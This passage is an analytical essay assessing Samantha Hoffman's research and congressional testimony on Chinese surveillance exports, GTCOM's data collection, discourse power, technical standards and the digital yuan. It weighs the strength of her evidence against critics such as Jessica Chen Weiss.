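Hoffman took her export figures from *Mapping China's Technology Giants*, an ASPI report and online map that she and four colleagues published in April 2019. In her written testimony, she cited 75 "Smart City-Public Security" projects, most of them involving Huawei. The equipment included cameras, command centres, and face and number-plate recognition.

In her spoken testimony, Hoffman first told the committee of 47 examples and later of 46 smart cities. She had probably confused projects with countries, since The Daily Wire later reported that the database showed 75 projects in 46 countries, and Schiff also spoke of 46 countries.

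ASPI's researchers chose a sample of large companies, 12 in the first edition, and mapped what ASPI's *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021) calls their "major points of overseas presence". They did not attempt a complete count. By November 2019 the map showed 115 smart-city and public-security projects, according to JD Supra, but it then covered 23 companies, so the increase is weak evidence of how fast exports were growing.

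Other counts suggest that 75 was low. Greitens (2020) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study that counted 52 countries, while Huawei claimed to serve more than 700 cities in over 100 countries, though it had reason to inflate those numbers. The think-tank figures are not independent of each other, because CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* lists ASPI among its sources.

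These counts don't measure what happened after installation. ASPI reported in 2021 that Huawei's projects in Islamabad, Lahore and Punjab had all run into political, technical or financial trouble. In a first attempt to explain the pattern, Hoffman's colleague Nathan Ruser had found that smart-city or 5G deals were about 3.5 times more likely where there were loans or similar assistance. Hoffman mentioned the number but called it preliminary and "not scientific".

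### Jessica Chen Weiss's reply

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell, told the same committee that American fears "get the challenge from Beijing wrong". In her written statement, Weiss (2019) accepted that Chinese exports had made surveillance cheaper for authoritarian governments, but denied that this amounted to a plan to remake other countries in China's image. She argued that the Party wanted to protect itself and that its model had little appeal abroad.

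She thought local politics decided how governments used the equipment. Ecuador had bought a Chinese surveillance system, and many Ecuadorans complained that it had too few staff to watch the footage or respond to crimes. The government that took office in 2017 began investigating the system's abuses and let *The New York Times* see its records. Asked why China sold such systems, Weiss said the main motive was economic, and that more people should ask why foreign governments wanted them.

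Hoffman worried about how the Party could use a contract "when it wants to", for example against the roughly 10,000 Uyghurs living in Turkey, where the mobile operator Turkcell had agreed to work with Huawei on 5G and smart cities. She did not claim that China was trying to install copies of its own system. Weiss wanted to know how likely such use was, in what kind of conflict it might happen, and how much a ban would harm American innovation.

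The Ecuador case is good evidence that a change of government can change what happens to a surveillance system, but it doesn't show whether anyone in China had access to the data. Uganda, which Hoffman used as an example in 2021, has a similar limit. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan intelligence agents spy on opposition politicians, but the request came from Ugandans, as Weiss's account would predict. To support her claim about the Party, Hoffman would need cases in which Chinese officials made the request.

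Their advice to Congress overlapped more than their diagnoses. Hoffman made six recommendations:

1. Write a long-term strategy that covers the economy, technology, education and human rights as well as national security.
2. Strengthen American competitiveness and look after existing alliances.
3. Use existing regulation to make companies and research institutes weigh the risks before joining harmful projects.
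4. Review export controls on emerging technology, and put organisations involved in abuses on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.
5. Use the Global Magnitsky Act, a sanctions law, against companies and others who enable human rights violations.
6. Tighten data privacy rules, especially on exporting data and storing it abroad.

Weiss also wanted a stronger response on Xinjiang and criticised the government for apparently shelving Magnitsky sanctions during trade talks. She too favoured privacy laws. But she opposed containment and wanted Washington to confront particular Chinese actions while cooperating on problems such as climate change.

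### The forecast about unusable data

In 2019, Hoffman told the committee that data from the Xinjiang app might not be much use for predictive policing yet, but could become "a lot more useful" when the technology caught up. In her written testimony, she made the same prediction about social credit data across China.

By 2025 the technology had improved a great deal. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes police in command centres working from data that AI has sifted for them. Language models can let them search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, and can suggest where and when to send patrols. Shared systems in the regions around Beijing and Shanghai together cover more than a fifth of China's population. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as recommend them,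 with Wuyishan and Yichang as its first sites. An ASPI study reported by CNN found that the authorities were using AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods.

Hoffman was right that analysis would catch up with data collection. Whether the data she had in mind became useful for predicting events is less clear. Searching live video for a hoodie doesn't require records from 2019, and choosing patrol routes is a modest kind of forecasting. To judge whether the data helped police predict protests, researchers would need to know how many protests the police foresaw and how many false alarms they had.

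The integration she expected is also incomplete. Weber found that cities and provinces had bought from different suppliers, so police software often did not work with other services in the same city. Robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and the police maxim is "digital assistants, not digital deciders". His most alarming passage describes a hypothetical AI system that punishes everyone who attended a protest.

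Chinese security officials care most about preventing large crowds, and Weber records two notable failures to do so. In November 2022, thousands of people in several cities protested against the covid lockdowns. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones but were still taken by surprise.

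## Data collection abroad and control of digital infrastructure

Hoffman argues that the Party collects data abroad as well as at home because it must understand hostile foreign opinion before it can change it. She points to the phrase "international social management", used under Xi, as a sign that the central idea of her thesis now applies outside China too.

### From discourse power to commercial data

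Chinese officials call the goal "discourse power" (*huayuquan*), a state's ability to set the terms in which it and the world are discussed. According to *Chinese discourse power* (2023), a study by DFRLab, an American group that tracks disinformation, China's leaders believe it will help them spread their norms and values and make the United States less central to world affairs.

In 2010 Lu Wei, then a vice-president of the state news agency Xinhua and later China's chief internet regulator, wrote that discourse power needs both "collection power" and "communication power". Communication power is easier to see from abroad. By early 2009 the finance ministry had reportedly budgeted 45 billion yuan (about $6.5 billion) to expand Xinhua, China Central Television, the *People's Daily* and other outlets overseas, according to the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

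Hoffman was more interested in data collection. Her 2021 NED paper, *Double-Edged Sword*, quotes Jiang Jianguo, a senior official at the agency that then regulated the press and broadcasting. In 2013 he said that propagandists had to understand the "psychology and acceptance habits of foreign audiences" to fit their content to each one. Hoffman acknowledges that advertisers work in much the same way. They learn about people from their searches, purchases and posts.

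Hoffman argues that the Party can collect data abroad without hacking. A Chinese company with foreign customers acquires data about them in the normal course of business, usually with their consent. The Party can call on that company for help, as the Intelligence Law makes explicit. It may therefore obtain lawfully, and in bulk, much of what a spy would have to steal. This is a sound argument about what the Party could do, but Hoffman needed evidence from a specific company to show that it was happening.

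### GTCOM

In "Engineering global consent", which ASPI published on 14 October 2019, Hoffman examined Global Tone Communication Technology (GTCOM), a translation company in Beijing. GTCOM belongs to China Publishing Group, a state-owned enterprise that the Central Propaganda Department supervises. It sells translation software and hardware and describes its business as "cross-language big data".

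Hoffman's summary in Open Forum, *Engineering consent*, reports GTCOM's claims about the scale of its data collection. The company said it collected data in more than 65 languages, and that a single platform, which followed traditional and social media, took in 10 terabytes a day and 2–3 petabytes a year. It also collected anything that customers translated with its services. According to a later ASPI project, GTCOM also supplies software and connected devices, mainly to other Chinese technology companies, and says it has access to the data they produce.

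These numbers come from the company's publicity and don't fit together very well. Ten terabytes a day is about 3.65 petabytes a year, more than the annual figure. Hoffman equates the daily total with 5 trillion words of plain text, but GTCOM also boasted of mining 16,000 words a second, or only about 1.4 billion a day, according to an Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) investigation reproduced in MacroBusiness' *4Corners* (2019). Images and video might explain some of the gap, or the figures may measure different things. Either way, they are better evidence of what GTCOM wanted customers to believe than of how much data it held.

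GTCOM's director of big data, Liang Haoyu, said openly that the company was building up its ability to recognise objects, settings and faces alongside text and voices, so that it could monitor security risks in real time. He said that in future it would be able to find a requested face and provide "technical support and assistance for state security". According to a slide beside him at a 2017 presentation, 90 percent of military-grade intelligence could be obtained from open data.

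According to Hoffman, GTCOM's data is used in four kinds of products for the Party-state: propaganda, intelligence, government services, and credit ratings linked to the social credit system. Some of her main claims have much stronger evidence than others.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Central Propaganda Department supervises GTCOM's parent company | Corporate structure | Documented |
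| GTCOM collects petabytes of data a year from around the world | The company's publicity | Company claim |
| GTCOM wants to use face recognition for state security | Liang's public statement | Stated aim |
| GTCOM's foreign data helps the Party influence foreign opinion | Ownership, products and stated aims | Inference |

In the NED paper, Hoffman writes that it is "not immediately clear" what all the data will eventually be used for, and that to some degree the Party collects data first and considers how to use it later. She still thinks the propaganda department's supervision suggests an intent to build tools for manipulating public debate abroad, such as AI-generated comments, images and videos.

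She also mentions reports that GTCOM had applied for patents on a translation method using generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The same technique can produce deepfakes, but its use in translation is little evidence that GTCOM plans to make them.

### The partners reply

GTCOM had agreements with better-known companies, and Hoffman lists Huawei and Alibaba Cloud as its strategic partners. In the *South China Morning Post* article *China harvesting data on global scale, Australian report warns*, Zheng drew attention to a third partner, Haiyun Data, which supplied data-visualisation platforms to Chinese police, including in Xinjiang. Neither that article nor the ABC's included a reply from GTCOM, and Haiyun did not answer the ABC's questions.

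The University of New South Wales had signed a memorandum of understanding with GTCOM to test its technology. A university spokesman said GTCOM had "no influence on any of UNSW's programs". That may be true, but it does not address Hoffman's concern about the data and expertise the company might gain.

Chinese media reported in January 2019 that the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) was opening a joint AI laboratory with Haiyun, and a UTS professor had posed for a photograph with a signed agreement. In a statement, UTS (2019) called the Chinese report inaccurate and "a complete misrepresentation". It said its only work with Haiyun was a project, begun in 2018, on reading Chinese handwriting in the margins of printed documents. It denied any relationship with GTCOM or a body called the Language Big Data Alliance.

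UTS had its reputation to protect, and the photograph shows that something was signed. Even so, the episode shows a weakness in Hoffman's kind of evidence. Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to exaggerate their foreign partnerships and their data volumes, so a researcher who works from their announcements will tend to overstate both. Such claims need confirmation from the foreign side, which the ABC sought in this case.

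Hoffman's recommendations in 2019 were fairly mild. She wanted governments to strengthen privacy law and the schemes that make foreign influence transparent, fund data literacy programmes, and rethink how they deal with foreign propaganda. Her account of the stakes was more sweeping. In the full newspaper story, carried by LINE Today, she says that choosing Chinese service technology increasingly means accepting "the party-state's values system". The products she had in mind included smart parking meters, and her claim is hard to defend for all of them.

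GTCOM continued to expand after the publicity. On 18 June 2025 it agreed with the Malaysian Institute of Translation & Books to build a national AI translation platform for Malaysia, according to Science and Technology Daily's *GTCOM Establishes a Strategic Partnership with ITBM* (2025). The partners plan a Chinese–Malay translation system and a national database of texts, with the Malaysian side contributing language research and data. The chairman of China Publishing Group attended the signing, which supports Hoffman's account of the ownership. The state newspaper also wrote that the project would help to build a "China-Malaysia national discourse system", so Chinese state media themselves link translation to discourse. Hoffman's argument depends heavily on who would hold the database and on what terms, which the newspaper did not report.

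### Mapping the rest of the system

Because one company could be an exception, Hoffman and three co-authors looked for other examples in the State Department-funded project on China's propaganda system. ASPI released the report in May 2024, although the citation on the project's website is dated November 2023.

According to *About the project*, the team began with the Central Propaganda Department and worked outwards through company databases, shareholder records, subsidiaries and cooperation agreements. They also included companies from the official lists of "key cultural exporters". Four departments, including the propaganda department, choose these companies, and private firms on the lists receive tax breaks and other benefits that state-owned firms enjoy. After several months of mapping, the team narrowed the work to five case studies.

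The clearest parallel to GTCOM is the People's Public Opinion Cloud. It draws on about half a million information sources in 182 countries and 42 languages, according to *Truth and Reality with Chinese Characteristics* (Hoffman, Hoja and colleagues, 2024). Government bodies and companies can use it, and its tools let public-security agencies follow sentiment on sensitive events. At least as the operator describes it, this is a documented case of a Chinese system monitoring foreign media and offering the results to the state. Companies in other countries also sell media monitoring to their own governments, so the service is less unusual than its size might suggest.

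The report's argument is weaker for consumer apps. It names the shopping app Temu, the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2023, and calls it "likely" that the propaganda system receives data from such companies. It describes a similar risk with the video game *Genshin Impact*, whose developers receive state support. A subsidy shows that officials want a Chinese game to succeed abroad, but not that propagandists receive its players' data. South Korea and France also subsidise cultural exports.

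The mapping method has the same limit. A line on a network diagram may represent ownership, a shareholding or a cooperation agreement, none of which necessarily involves sharing data. The team also selected companies for their links to the propaganda system, so the map shows that GTCOM was not an isolated case, but not how common such links are among Chinese technology companies in general.

### Cases in which officials asked for data

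In the NED paper, Hoffman gave two cases stronger than anything in the GTCOM study, because in each one Chinese officials made a request and a company, or someone inside it, complied.

Airbnb shared data on its users with Chinese authorities. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2020 that officials had made an unwritten request to the company in 2019 for more, including "real-time data" such as the moment a user first makes a reservation. An executive resigned over the sharing. In December 2020, American prosecutors filed a complaint alleging that a Zoom employee had passed user information to Chinese security officials and shut down video calls that people outside China had organised about the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

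Hoffman reasons that if officials can do this to American companies, Chinese ones have no meaningful power to resist. But she also cites a *Financial Times* report that some private Chinese companies refused to give local governments their users' location data early in the covid-19 outbreak. She treats the refusals as a temporary flaw in the system. They may equally mean that a company's freedom to refuse depends on who is asking, and that a city government has much less leverage than the Ministry of State Security. Both American cases concern surveillance and censorship of particular people or events, whereas her theory of discourse power is about shaping the opinions of whole populations.

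In a third example, Zimbabwe agreed in 2018 to send its citizens' biometric data to CloudWalk, a Chinese company that was to build a national face-recognition database for the country. The data could support coercion in other countries, because it would make CloudWalk's software better at recognising people of different ethnic groups and so easier to sell elsewhere. Hoffman could not tell whether the deal had gone ahead.

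The paper also extended the argument from data to technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. Hoffman thinks the Party understands better than democracies do that a buyer can't remove what a designer has built in. Her best example is a 2015 Chinese standard for face recognition in security systems, which police bureaus, a military university and camera makers such as Hikvision helped draft. It has fields for a person's nationality and ethnicity. In Xinjiang, such a field helps police single out Uyghurs.

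China's role in the international standards bodies has grown. The number of committee secretariats it held at the International Organization for Standardization rose by 73 percent between 2011 and 2020. However, that figure is given without a starting number, and it doesn't show what the standards contain. Many technical standards have no political content. An objection to the ethnicity field is a reason to read each proposal closely, which is roughly what Hoffman recommends when she urges civil-society groups to join the standards bodies.

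### Digital currency

Payments are an especially revealing kind of commercial data. In October 2020, Hoffman and six co-authors published an ASPI report on the digital yuan, electronic cash issued by China's central bank. The bank promised "controllable anonymity", meaning that users could hide their identity from one another but the bank could still see who had paid whom. Officials justified this as a way to stop money laundering, terrorist financing and tax evasion. Hoffman and her co-authors objected that the Party decides what counts as terrorism and has applied the word to peaceful dissent.

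They expected the early effects to be mostly domestic. They thought the currency might gradually spread abroad through Chinese tourists, students and traders, and that Beijing might require foreigners to use it for some business with China. This would let the Party watch, and perhaps influence, economic behaviour outside China.

Hoffman testified about this work before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 15 April 2021, as one of three witnesses on a panel about digital currency. The commissioners were a sympathetic audience. Co-chair Michael Wessel opened the hearing by saying that China had "no truly private companies of any scale or importance", according to the commission's transcript, *An Assessment of the CCP's Economic Ambitions, Plans, and Metrics of Success* (2021).

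Her fellow panellists had each written on the subject. Yaya Fanusie, of the Center for a New American Security, held a similar view to hers. He had argued in a paper that January that the digital yuan would add financial data to the Party's existing means of surveillance, which concerned him more than any early threat to the dollar. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, put more weight on the central bank's desire for a public alternative to Alipay and WeChat Pay, the two private services that dominated Chinese mobile payments. He doubted that a digital format would do much to increase the yuan's use abroad while China restricted the movement of money across its borders.

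Chorzempa's point about capital controls is a serious problem for the international part of the ASPI argument. Foreigners have little reason to hold a currency they can't freely move, so the Party would have few of their payments to collect data on. His point doesn't affect the domestic part of the argument. But the state could already demand records from Alipay and WeChat Pay, so the gain for surveillance was more in speed and convenience than in new power.

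### Physical infrastructure and later work

In her 2022 chapter for NBR, "Securing the Foundation", Hoffman turned to physical digital infrastructure. Later chapters in the volume cover Chinese digital platforms, by Karen Sutter, and technical standards, both of which depend on equipment that someone has to build and maintain. GTCOM has claimed to receive data from devices it supplied, a small example of what a supplier may gain. Hoffman's later work with Charles Parton on cellular modules applied similar reasoning to a single component.

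Hoffman has since turned to Chinese biotechnology, another field rich in data, in an article CEPA published in July 2026. At the 2021 hearing, Wessel had already called "massive data collection" a key feature of the Party's strategy for synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for uses from medicine to farming. Hoffman's forthcoming book, *China's Mobilization State*, appears, judging by its title, to return to the mobilisation system she described in her thesis.

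### Access, use and the cost of restrictions

Critics can accept most of Hoffman's facts and still object that access to data and intent to use it do not prove that it was used. Her published work on GTCOM does not trace any foreign data from the company to a propaganda campaign that relied on it. The campaigns publicly known at the time looked crude. In June 2020 Twitter removed a network of accounts linked to the Chinese state that posted mostly about Hong Kong's democracy movement and an exiled billionaire, and Hoffman herself called the effort "not highly sophisticated".

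Hoffman gives the same answer she gave Congress about the Xinjiang data, that better tools will make it useful later. She has a point about timing, because a government that waits for proof may by then depend on the supplier. But she could give the same answer however many years passed without a case.

Other analysts have reached conclusions similar to hers. Recorded Future judged that Chinese propagandists "almost certainly" use data on online behaviour to understand their audiences, though this does not establish how much difference the data makes. In November 2025 a White House memo claimed that Alibaba passes customers' IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records to the Chinese authorities and military. The *Financial Times* could not verify this, and the company called it "completely false", according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025).

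UTS defended its international research by listing what it had produced, including water meters that detect leaks and drones that spot sharks, and argued that Australia had to work with both China and the United States. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, has argued that banning Chinese companies would still leave Americans exposed, because data brokers sell much of the same information to whoever will pay.

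This criticism mostly does not apply to Hoffman's early proposals. A strong privacy law covers both data brokers and Chinese apps, and is worth having even if her reading of the Party is wrong. She is wary of policies that treat all countries the same, which she thinks "often obscure important realities", but the privacy laws she recommends are policies of this kind. They are also probably the cheapest protection on her list.

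In the 2024 report, Hoffman and colleagues go further and call on governments to define machine learning and cloud data as surveillance or dual-use goods, which would allow export controls on them, and to tighten the rules for e-commerce and gaming. They also suggest that any technology company with direct links to China's propaganda system could be required to register as a foreign agent. Registration would cost little and give customers useful information. Export controls on machine learning and cloud data could affect much of the ordinary digital economy, including companies with no connection to China, and the report does not estimate the cost.
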